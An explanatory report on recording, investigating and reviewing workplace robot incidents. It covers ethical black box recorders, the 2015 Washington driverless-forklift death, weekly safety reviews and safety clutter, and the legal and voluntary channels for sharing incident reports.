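Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots, which would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard for service robots that interact with people, not for factory machinery. One of the recorder's records identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another summarises what is in storage. The rest contain operating data: sensor readings, camera images, each motor's demanded and actual positions, commands from people, and the robot's decisions, ideally with a reason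 such as "obstacle detected". Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

A factory or warehouse would need something more demanding than the draft. By default, the recorder samples the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and saves a camera image every ten, so a cart could hit someone and stop between two samples. The operating records must include the time, but motor positions, camera images and decisions are optional. The draft has no dedicated field for the type of stop or the version of the learned model, although manufacturers can add their own fields. Its checksum would reveal accidental damage to a record, but someone who deliberately edited the record could compute a new checksum.

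A sample listing in the draft contains an example of a clock problem. A command to halt and a later command to run have the same time, although the run command sits between records written 11 and 13 seconds after the halt command. This is presumably a typing error, but an investigator who sorted the records by time would conclude that somebody had told the robot to halt and run at the same time.

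A broader standard is further along. ISO/IEC 24970 will cover event logging in AI systems of every kind, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft but was not yet finished, and that a European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. The German engineering association VDE summarised the previous draft in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). Logging starts in response to routine operation, automated checks or human intervention, and the log includes errors, their severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. That matches much of what a site needs to know about the AI. The draft does not fix a format, however, so two robot makers could follow it and still produce logs that a site cannot easily combine. (Legal duties to keep records come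 up in the later section on sharing.)

Robot engineers want much richer data than either draft guarantees. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording sensor data without losing detail, along with the state of the robot's behaviour program and the variables in its controller. Software should then let an engineer move back and forth through the recording and see the robot's posture in 3D. The paper recommends this because supervising a robot live is stressful and a lot can happen very fast.

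A recorder can also fail without anyone noticing. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a separate monitor to collect evidence of how a fleet behaves. It warns that if the monitor takes its reference reading while the robot is still starting up, one of its checks may stop working and the record will still look normal. The proposal, which has eleven requirements, has not yet been validated empirically, but this possible failure is a good reason to test a recorder as regularly as an emergency stop button.

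### From the event to the return to service

Once everyone is safe, staff leave everything in place and write down who was there, which equipment was involved and how its controls were set. HSE wants this done quickly, before anyone moves anything or replaces a guard.

Data can disappear sooner than physical evidence. According to Winfield and colleagues, a flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. If a robot overwrites its data after a day and a worker first mentions a near miss two days later, the data is already gone. A button or phone app that immediately saves the last few minutes of data would prevent this loss, if any worker may use it.

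Someone then has to decide how thoroughly to investigate the event. HSE uses a grid with the worst potential consequence on one side, from minor to fatal, and the likelihood of a repeat on the other, from rare to certain. The result is one of four levels of investigation, ranging from a supervisor looking into the circumstances to a team that includes employee representatives and is supervised by senior managers. If a robot drops a pallet from height into an empty aisle, the event belongs near the top of the grid even though it caused no injury. RoSPA, Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, finds that businesses usually set the level by the severity of the injury instead, which is often a matter of chance.

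Using the grid takes some judgement. Almost any event with a heavy robot could kill somebody with enough bad luck, but marking every event "fatal" makes it impossible to rank them. It helps to ask what would have happened if a person had been standing where people actually stand.

Investigators should look past the first cause they find. HSE separates immediate causes, such as a missing guard, from underlying causes, such as skipped checks before start-up, and from root causes, which are nearly always failures of management or planning. It recommends asking why until the answers stop being useful, and says that operator error is rarely acceptable as the only cause. The same caution applies to the AI, which may have made the last visible mistake because a sensor was dirty or an integrator had fitted the wrong camera.

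Winfield and colleagues recommend a stricter method called why-because analysis. Investigators draw the chain of events, including things that should have happened but did not, and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. In a fictional example, a care robot fails to raise the alarm when an elderly woman falls, partly because disinfectant has damaged its sensors. The cleaner had wiped the robot down every week, as the retirement complex required. If the investigation stopped at "sensor failure", the sensors would be replaced, but the same cleaning routine would damage the new ones.

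Public accident records suggest that robot accidents usually result from several failures, all of them necessary. *AUDITA* (2026), a study of how to trace causes in groups of autonomous systems, draws on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every accident with more than one failure, the failures had to coincide for the harm to occur. The records are mostly short official narratives, whose writers may have left out failures that made no difference. If the pattern is real, though, removing any one of the failures would have prevented the accident, so an employer can choose the one it can remove most reliably. This is usually done with a change high in the hierarchy of controls. HSE treats an instruction to "take care" near a machine as a sign that the investigation did not go deep enough.

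Each action needs an owner and a deadline, and somebody has to check that it worked. For a robot, the check means recreating the situation under controlled conditions, with a dummy or a box where the person stood, and confirming that the robot now behaves safely. If the full investigation will take weeks, the robot can return earlier with restrictions, such as a lower speed or an area closed to people. The log entry stays open until the check is done and there has been no repeat in the log for an agreed period. HSE observes that organisations often overlook these final stages, and without them nothing changes in the long run.

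Logging incidents and near misses doesn't work if people expect punishment. Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, safety teams work separately from line managers, and the information they collect normally can't be used for discipline. A site that uses its robots' cameras to catch workers taking shortcuts should expect workers to report fewer near misses.

### The Washington forklift case

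On 9 December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water bottling plant. Washington State's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) program published the facts in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). This death may be the laser-guided forklift case in Layne's study.

The forklifts carried pallets of bottled water and navigated with lasers and reflectors. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody cleared the path. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to make an emergency stop before removing the obstacle, after which the vehicle would need a manual reset. If they skipped that step, the vehicle resumed by itself as soon as the obstacle was gone.

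Long strips of plastic wrap, which staff called "stringers", often tore off the pallets and hung from the forks in front of the sensors. Investigators believe the worker bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, to pull one out. Once the plastic was gone, the forks came down and crushed the worker against the wheel cover. The service worker who wiped the dirty reflector restarted a robot in the same way.

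The table is a log entry built from the facts that FACE published, which it describes as preliminary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 9 December 2015; time unknown |
| Place | Plant warehouse; exact position unknown |
| Task | Forklift: moving pallets. Worker: probably removing plastic from under the raised forks |
| People exposed | A dock coordinator, aged 45, about one year at the plant; later, the colleague who came to help |
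| Robot | Laser-guided forklift; individual vehicle, load, software version and safety settings unknown |
| Sensor data | Obstacle alarm, probably from the plastic; recordings unknown |
| Commanded and actual motion | Forks came down after the obstacle cleared; the vehicle later began to move again; commands, speeds and timings unknown |
| Stops | Protective stop first; probably no emergency stop before the worker reached in; the colleague made one afterwards |
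| Injury | Fatal, with severe injuries to the chest and jaw |
| Probable causes | Torn wrap; automatic restart; no sensor cover under the forks; no emergency stop before clearing |
| Action | Company trained staff to make an emergency stop first and to use a long-handled cutting tool |
| Owner and closing date | Unknown |

The colleague saw the worker slumped over the forklift, and then the forklift started moving again. It was probably continuing its task, but only the commands and sensor data from those seconds could confirm that or show why nothing on the vehicle responded to a person lying across it.

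All four probable causes pass the why-because test, because without any one of them the worker would probably have lived. Each side of the vehicle had an emergency stop button and a rope pull within easy reach, and a sticker warned people not to work under the forks. The company's fixes, and the written procedures, refresher training and spot checks that FACE recommended, mainly address the failure to use the emergency stop. The cutting tool is better because it keeps people out from under the forks, but they still have to fetch and use it. Wrap that does not tear would have removed the hazard, and a forklift that always waited for a manual restart when its forks were up would have made the mistake survivable.

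A log might have brought these options up earlier. Employees told the investigators that stringers frequently set off the alarms, and every alarm was an unexpected stop that the vehicle could have recorded. A simple search would have shown how often a forklift stopped for an obstacle and then resumed without an emergency stop in between. Some of those stops would have been for people walking past, so the count alone would not prove that workers were skipping the procedure, but a supervisor could have found out by watching workers clear a few of the obstacles.

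The most dangerous near misses would not have appeared in the machine's records. Whenever somebody reached under the forks without being hurt, the sensors could not detect the person and the vehicle continued its delivery, so only the worker or a bystander could have reported the incident.

A log might not have saved the worker, since people at the plant already knew about the stringers. It could have shown how often they occurred, with a potential severity of "fatal" and the name of the person responsible for fixing the problem. But someone with the authority to change the wrap or the restart setting would still have had to read the entry and act on it, which is why advocates of regular reviews want a fixed time for discussing the log.

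## The case for short, regular safety reviews

The bottling plant in Washington had a procedure for clearing obstacles, but its workers may have stopped following it long before anyone died. Advocates of regular reviews think most safety arrangements decay like this unless somebody keeps checking them. For example, a supervisor stacks pallets that block a clear view, or dust builds up on a sensor. The technician who knew why the carts slow down at the loading door leaves, and new staff learn the shortcuts from their coworkers.

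Some of the decay is physical. OSHA points out that a robot's program doesn't account for the gradual wear of its parts, so the robot can start to behave unexpectedly even though nobody has changed the program. Habit matters too. OSHA considers over-familiarity the most common human error in programming, installing and maintaining robots, because it leads people to put themselves where the robot can hit them.

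German figures suggest that tampering with safeguards is common on machinery in general. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, cites a 2006 study that found people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. A later survey of 840 workplace safety specialists pointed to tampering on more than a quarter of all machines and about 10,000 resulting injuries a year, according to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022). The two shares count different things, so they don't show an improvement, and the later one depends on what the specialists had noticed. Still, in a workplace with many machines, people have probably bypassed some of the safeguards.

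### What the standards ask of robot users

Before R15.06 had a part for users, employers could consult the Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019), which had sections on reviewing risk assessments, training, equipment modifications and managing change. It was only guidance, because a technical report of this kind cannot set formal requirements.

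The user part, ANSI/A3 R15.06-3-2025, was approved on 7 October 2025, according to The Robot Report. It takes up 29 of the 403 pages in the three-part standard. ANSI lists its subjects as safe operation, risk assessment and the safety of personnel, and Robotics & Automation News adds operating procedures and "ongoing safety practices". ANSI's catalogue entry, *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), describes the user part as guidance. None of these public descriptions says how often to hold reviews or how long a meeting should last.

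For mobile robots, the user part of R15.08 emphasises management of change, according to ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026). In practice, this means somebody assesses a change before making it, so that any hazards aren't first discovered during normal work.

### Four kinds of review

A site can split the checking into four kinds of review. Only the toolbox talk has a generally accepted length, and the other times in the table are rough suggestions.

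| Review | Length | Participants | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shift check of stops and sensors | 2 to 5 minutes per robot | Operator or technician | Checklist for that model; faults left from the last shift | Robot cleared for work, or out of service with a log entry |
| Toolbox talk | 5 to 15 minutes | Supervisor and crew, including temporary workers | One hazard from the log, or one change due that day | Questions and newly reported hazards |
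| Weekly or monthly log review | 10 minutes weekly, or up to an hour monthly | Supervisor, technician, a worker from the floor, a manager who can approve changes | Stops, near misses, robot-hours, open actions | Decisions, each with an owner and a date |
| Review after an event or change | 30 minutes to several days | Operations, maintenance and safety staff, and the workers affected | Event record or planned change; current risk assessment | Revised risk assessment; decision on whether the robot may run |

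In a pre-shift check, somebody looks for damage, dirt and tape, puts a test object in front of the scanner to see whether the robot stops, and presses the emergency stop if a test is due. At three minutes each, 20 carts would take an hour, so a large fleet may have to rotate the fuller checks. Cleaning needs particular care, as the accident with the dirty reflector showed. Staff have to shut the robot down and make sure it cannot restart before anyone starts cleaning. A safety scanner will usually stop the robot if the scanner's window gets too dirty, but a camera that feeds a learned model may keep running with a smeared lens and detect less. Staff should therefore clean the camera on a schedule and not wait for a fault message.

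Toolbox talks come from other kinds of work. *Effectiveness of Toolbox Talks as a Workplace Safety Intervention* (Kearney, Hisel and Staley, 2025) reviews 14 American studies of them, most in construction and the rest in dairy farming, mining and highway maintenance. (A later section covers the measured effects.) For a crew working around robots, a good subject would be specific, such as an aisle closure that will send the carts past the packing benches that day, because a general reminder to be careful near robots gives workers nothing to do differently.

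The log review needs somebody who can approve a change. If nobody at the review has the authority to move a rack or take a cart out of service, the group can only pass the problem on, and it will probably be back on the agenda the following week.

For the review after an event or change, the clearest list of triggers is in SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022). SafeWork NSW is the workplace safety regulator of New South Wales in Australia, although the guide notes that its contents do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy. It covers collaborative robots and calls for a risk assessment before a robot first enters a workspace, and again:

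- when the robot moves into a new workspace
- when someone alters its surroundings
- when a process changes or staff apply it in a new way
- after a near miss or incident.

The guide also calls periodic review mandatory. It sets no interval, but its form has a space for the next planned date.

These triggers suit mobile robots, since a warehouse floor changes more often than most workbenches. The last one needs interpretation, because a site where workers report freely may log several near misses a week, and redoing the whole assessment each time would soon discourage them from reporting. It makes more sense to reassess only the task involved, unless the event could have killed someone. The list also leaves out software updates, which may need retesting even if nothing on the floor has changed.

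SafeWork NSW wants a mixed team, with people from areas such as maintenance, quality, design and purchasing, and notes that the law there requires employers to consult the workers involved. *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (Guertler, Amin and colleagues, 2022), part of the research behind the guide, recommends treating the robot, its tools, the workplace and the workflow as one connected system. Purchasing belongs on the team because buying decisions can affect how the robot works. If a buyer switches to a cheaper, shinier wrap, for example, a picking robot's camera may start to misjudge the edges of boxes, and the buyer may be the only person who knows what changed.

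The team then scores each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect in time, and multiplies the three scores. A total of 9 to 18 calls for a high level of action, and 27 calls for immediate action. In one of the guide's examples, only floor markings keep people away from a robot. The hazard scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, and adding a laser scanner cuts the likelihood to 1 and the total to 6. A very severe hazard that is unlikely and easy to detect totals only 3. Under the guide, the team therefore gives specific attention to any hazard that scores 3 in any category.

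Short reviews can't replace a full technical check. OSHA recommends periodic validation that covers the risk assessment, drawings, training documents, safety settings and sensors, plus measured contact forces for robots that rely on limiting force. It warns that a simple visual inspection is not enough. However, people at a weekly meeting can notice when the validation is overdue.

### A ten-minute weekly review in a warehouse

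The figures in this example are invented. A warehouse has 20 mobile robot carts that each run about 70 hours a week, for a total of about 1,400 robot-hours a week. On the Friday of week 4, the shift supervisor, a technician, a packer and the site manager meet beside the packing lane.

| Minutes | Item | From the log (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Overdue actions | One: a cracked bumper on cart 12 | Technician takes cart 12 out of service today |
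| 2–4 | Injuries and near misses | No injuries; three near misses, two of them where aisle 7 crosses the packing lane | Discuss the crossing next |
| 4–7 | Biggest change in protective stops | 434 at the same crossing, against 140 in week 1 | Everyone goes to look after the meeting |
| 7–8 | Changes due next week | Twelve agency workers start on Monday | Supervisor shows them the crossing and the stop buttons |
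| 8–10 | Owners and dates | Three new actions | Supervisor reads them back and enters them in the log |

The technician also worked out the rate of stops at the crossing. The last row of the next table, for week 8, comes from the later check.

| Week (invented figures) | Robot-hours | Protective stops at the crossing | Stops per 100 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 140 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 154 | 11 |
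| 3 | 1,260 | 378 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 434 | 31 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 112 | 8 |

The problem occurred at nearly the same rate in weeks 3 and 4. The raw count rose by about 15% because two carts were away for repair in week 3, so the fleet ran for fewer hours that week. Whatever went wrong happened around the start of week 3, so the group can ask what changed then.

At the crossing they find pallets of returned goods stacked on the corner. The returns team has been leaving them there since it lost its usual space at the start of week 3. Packers walk round the stack and straight into the path of the carts. The carts have stopped every time so far, but their scanners can't see through the pallets either, so a cart has less distance to brake when someone steps out from behind the stack.

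The altered surroundings and the near misses are both triggers on the SafeWork NSW list, so the group reassesses the crossing that afternoon. It scores 3 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, which multiply to 18. The supervisor suggests a sign, but the packer says nobody will read it at shift change, when most of the stops happen. They settle on a marked bay for returns at the other end of the aisle and a rail at the corner, so that people cross three metres further along, where there is a clear line of sight between them and the carts. The site manager approves the plan, and the carts run at reduced speed there until the rail is up on Tuesday. The new score is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, with severity still at 3 because the carts are as heavy as before.

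By week 8 the rate has fallen to 8, but that alone does not justify closing the action. Stops would also fall if somebody had shrunk the carts' scanner zones, if the fleet software had rerouted the carts, or if the warehouse was quiet. The technician checks that the checksum of the safety settings has not changed, that about as many carts pass through the crossing as before, and that stops have not risen at the next crossing. The supervisor watches a shift change. They then close the action, and the supervisor tells the packers at the next toolbox talk that their two reports got the pallets moved.

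### When reviews become clutter

The obvious objection is that this warehouse had something to find. Many weekly meetings will have nothing new to discuss, and after a few months people may just be reading out numbers while everyone else waits to get back to work.

Researchers call safety activity that adds no safety "safety clutter". For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. One crew had three meetings before work, the first at 6:25, and didn't start the job until 9:25. A supervisor described a crew hearing about the same heat hazard at three meetings in one day. One person received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, because managers kept pushing for higher numbers.

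A field trial of "Take 5" cards, short checklists that workers fill in before a task, is more troubling for advocates of reviews. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports on a large construction project during periods when the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. The researchers found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made people more alert, taught them about hazards or helped the company manage risks. Some workers thought the cards were useful, but only for other people. The researchers concluded that the cards stayed in use largely because they left a record that could deflect blame after an accident.

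A signed pre-shift checklist for a robot could easily turn out the same way. The trial is weaker evidence against toolbox talks and log reviews, because a Take 5 is a generic form that a worker or small team completes alone. One forerunner of the Take 5, which began in Quebec's mines, had supervisors inspect the workplace and equipment, watch how people were working and discuss a safety topic with them. A card recorded the visit. Later versions still used the card but mostly left out the discussion.

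Clutter also builds up because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction, including contractors, regulators and unions. One described companies adding Take 5 cards because nobody read the 60- or 90-page method statements. Another company introduced live vehicle tracking but still made its drivers fill in the old journey form. A warehouse that kept a paper tally of robot stops after its fleet software began recording them would make the same mistake.

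Defenders reply that the fault is in how sites run these activities, and Raheemy and colleagues largely agree. They attribute clutter to particular features, such as a repeated briefing or a report that nobody reads, and say that the same activity can be useful on one site and wasteful on another. They found pre-job meetings held in a trailer, far from the work and long before it began. Holding the meeting at the crossing just before the shift would fix that at no cost.

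Kearney and colleagues collected other features that seem to help. Talks work better when they cover the hazards of that day's tasks, when workers discuss the problem in small groups, and when supervisors have learned how to lead a discussion. Drawings and true stories hold people's attention, and materials have to suit the crew's languages and backgrounds. Experienced workers were often the hardest to engage because they found the talks redundant. With robots, it may help to ask these workers what unexpected things the carts have done lately, since they are the most likely to know. Most of the review's advice comes from individual studies whose quality it did not formally assess, so the advice is better treated as sensible practice than as proof.

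Visible follow-up probably matters most. A worker who reports a blind corner and sees the pallets gone the next week has a reason to report something else, but if the corner stays on the agenda for two months, workers learn that reporting is pointless. Reviews are also most likely to fail at follow-up, because managers often already know about the problem. EUROGIP reports that company management mostly tolerated the tampering in the German survey. A supervisor who lets people tape over a scanner to meet a target is unlikely to put that on the agenda, which is a good reason to include a worker from the floor and occasionally have somebody from another department run the meeting.

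The reply also has a weakness, because if every useless meeting counts as badly run, no evidence could count against meetings. A site can avoid this by deciding in advance what would make it drop a review. It should keep the pre-shift stop test even if the test never finds a fault, because each pass shows that the stop worked that morning. The case for keeping a weekly meeting is much weaker if the meeting has changed nothing in three months. Lim and colleagues caution that nobody has tested what happens when sites remove supposed clutter, and that some of it may be protecting people. A large warehouse could test this by holding the meeting in alternate months, as the Take 5 researchers did with the cards, and comparing how many hazards people report and how quickly somebody fixes them.

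## The case for sharing incident reports beyond the company

Imagine a warehouse with 20 carts that each run 70 hours a week, or about 73,000 robot-hours a year in total. Suppose the carts share a fault that makes one of them fail to stop for a person once in every 500,000 robot-hours. The warehouse would see this about once in seven years, and staff might well blame bad luck. But if 300 similar warehouses used the same cart, one of them would see the failure almost every week. This invented example shows why some people want a shared log. Each warehouse would have at most one or two puzzling entries, and only someone who could read all of them would see the pattern.

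The case for sharing incident reports is stronger for AI-driven robots than for older ones. Every robot running the same version of a learned model has the same weaknesses, whereas a part such as a bearing wears out on one machine at a time. A maker can update a whole fleet overnight, which can spread a new weakness to every robot or correct an existing one if the maker has heard about it.

Many makers already collect data from their customers' robots, so they may notice some patterns without formal reporting. But that data leaves out people the robot never detected, and a maker has commercial reasons not to tell one customer about an accident at another customer's site. Advocates of shared logs therefore want reports to reach regulators and other users too. A regulator can order a recall, and another user can check whether its own site has the same blind corner or scanner setting.

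### What companies must report by law

Existing laws cover only parts of this. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Channel | Who reports | What | How fast | Who can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US injury log | Employer | Work injuries that need more than first aid | Entry within 7 days; many larger sites send data to OSHA yearly | Workers and OSHA; OSHA publishes part of the data | In force |
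| US severe injury report | Employer | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations, loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | OSHA; the public can read many of the non-fatal reports | In force |
| UK dangerous-occurrence report | Employer or whoever controls the premises | Events on a fixed list, even if nobody was hurt | Without delay, with a report within 10 days | The safety regulator; the public mostly sees statistics | In force |
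| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Does not apply directly to machinery; equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Nobody by default; the machine keeps records | Software changes and some safety decisions | No reporting deadline | National authorities, on request | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

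The American reporting duties apply only when someone is injured, so they exclude near misses. Reports also don't have to include the robot's maker, model or software version. Sanders and colleagues, who used the severe injury reports, called for more structured and detailed descriptions.

*Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of incidents involving commercial robots, shows how little a record can contain. It is based on a single OSHA document. On 12 June 2021, an employee was working on one automated guided vehicle when a second one approached and hit the employee's leg with its forks. The entry gives no location, maker or model, so another company with the same vehicles could learn that a second vehicle is a hazard during repairs, but not that the accident involved its own model.

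British law requires employers to report some events that hurt nobody. The list of these "dangerous occurrences" includes the collapse or overturning of lifting equipment, so it should cover a driverless forklift that tips over in an empty aisle. But it has no general entry for robots, so if a robotic cart drives at a worker who jumps clear, the employer usually doesn't have to report it.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to what advocates want. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops and sells it, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), these include deaths, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. The European Commission's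 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the first aim of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, which is also the argument for a shared log.

Robot makers were expecting to have to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, but this duty no longer applies to them directly. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act by moving machinery into a part where most provisions, including Article 73, don't apply. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP stresses that the EU has not abandoned the requirements for machines. For other high-risk AI systems, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 or 2 August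 2028, depending on the category.

Until the new machinery requirements apply, a manufacturer whose robot seriously injures someone in the EU has no AI-specific duty to report the injury. More general duties still apply to employers, who must report accidents under national law, and to manufacturers, who must tell the authorities if they believe one of their machines presents a risk.

Even after 2028, the duty may cover few robots. Machinery normally counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs an outside assessment, and the relevant categories in the machinery rules cover machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. A humanoid that uses AI to detect people might qualify, but a cart with a conventional safety scanner probably would not, even if its learned planner steered it towards a worker. Manufacturers have complained that the category's meaning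 is unsettled, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. One question is whether it includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as many do.

### Records that stay in the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires records but not incident reports. From 20 January 2027, new machines must collect evidence of interventions in their software, and Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* notes that this includes authorised interventions. The control system must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year.

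This would help an investigator who needs to know which software a robot was running when it hit someone. But the regulation requires these two logs only so that a manufacturer can prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives the employer no right to read them and doesn't require anyone to share them with other users. An employer that wants the data for its own investigations should write access into the purchase contract.

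Manufacturers have tried to delay some of these requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the sections on software interventions and control systems until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. According to IBF Solutions, the signatories estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture, and up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers. Those figures come from companies asking for a delay, and they cover cybersecurity measures as well as logs. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed an earlier version of the request, partly arguing that companies that had put off the work would not do it even with more time.

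The delay does not appear in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to July 2026. *Webinar*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, also gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains. A full notification must follow within 72 hours. If this duty covers a robot, its maker must report a hack within a day, but the duty does not apply when the robot breaks a worker's leg because its model misread the scene.

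### Databases built from news reports

Public databases are meant to fill some of the gap. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check it and decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies more on software, which groups news stories about the same event, then summarizes and classifies the event.

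The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it could have done so. The software behind its monitor does not always apply the distinction well. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* covers a former engineer who claims that the robot maker Figure AI fired him after he warned that its humanoids could fracture a human skull. The software classed the case as an incident, even though its own explanation reads "the harm has not yet occurred". Anyone counting robot injuries from the monitor's labels would include a lawsuit in which no robot had injured anyone.

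Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. After screening the OECD's entries for actual harm and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016. They warn that the databases depend on media coverage and so miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies.

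The bias is probably severe for workplaces. Most of the Ohio claims were for minor injuries, and few journalists would write about a bruised foot in a warehouse. Reporters also can't freely enter factories, whereas anyone on the pavement can film a driverless car. The databases provide useful examples of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it happens or which workplace robot is safer.

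One warehouse accident that reached the news happened at an Amazon site in New Jersey on 5 December 2018, when an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent and released concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in pepper spray. The accident sent 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition, and responders treated 30 more at the scene. The database record does not include the machine's maker or how much AI it used, if any. A safety manager elsewhere could reasonably decide to keep robots away from aerosol cans, but would need Amazon's own investigation to find out whether the gripper, the software or the can's storage was at fault.

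### What companies tell investors

A company can be legally required to disclose its risks and still not mention an accident like this. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings covered the harms in the incident databases. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. A human coder who checked samples largely agreed with the models' sorting.

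For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had made filings both before and after the event. In half of these incidents, no filing named the type of risk involved. In 44.5%, filings named it both before and after, and in about 5%, only after. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

The researchers accepted that a general warning about possible flaws in a company's AI could count as disclosure of a specific failure, so even the incidents counted as disclosed often came with little information. One match was wrong, because Tesla's filings warned about failures of its vehicles, while the incident involved robots in its factories.

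Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports from before and after the bear-repellent accident. For eight of the 150 incidents involving Amazon, the company had already named the relevant type of risk in its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single accident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size. They also stress that an omission doesn't show that a company broke the law.

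Most of the 1,901 incidents did not involve robots, and securities filings are not written for safety managers. The study is still relevant because some people expect companies to disclose harm to others once it threatens their own profits. Injuries at a large employer may not threaten profits enough to prompt disclosure. Companies that only used an AI system had also disclosed the risk in just 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one, and most workplaces with robots use AI systems rather than supply them.

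### Cars, aircraft and mines

Driverless cars are covered by a kind of reporting system that workplace robots lack. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report many minor ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name, although companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential. NHTSA also warns that the figures do not account for how far each company's vehicles drive.

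An accident involving Cruise, a driverless taxi company, shows both the value of such reports and their main weakness. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged the person while trying to pull over. That one accident led Cruise to recall the software in all 950 of its vehicles. But its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The company filing a mandatory report has the most to lose from it, so a regulator needs some way to check the report, such as the video available in this case.

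Aviation relies on confidentiality for part of its reporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the US has received more than two million reports since 1976 from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove identifying information before adding some of the reports to a public database. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

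A reporting system like the one for pilots could collect near misses that the robot doesn't log and the employer doesn't report. A packer could describe how a cart came round a corner without slowing, and an analyst could compare that with reports from other sites. However, workers would not have the same incentive to report, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains protection from the regulator, while a warehouse worker is more likely to worry about a supervisor. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate how often near misses happen, since nobody knows how many go unreported.

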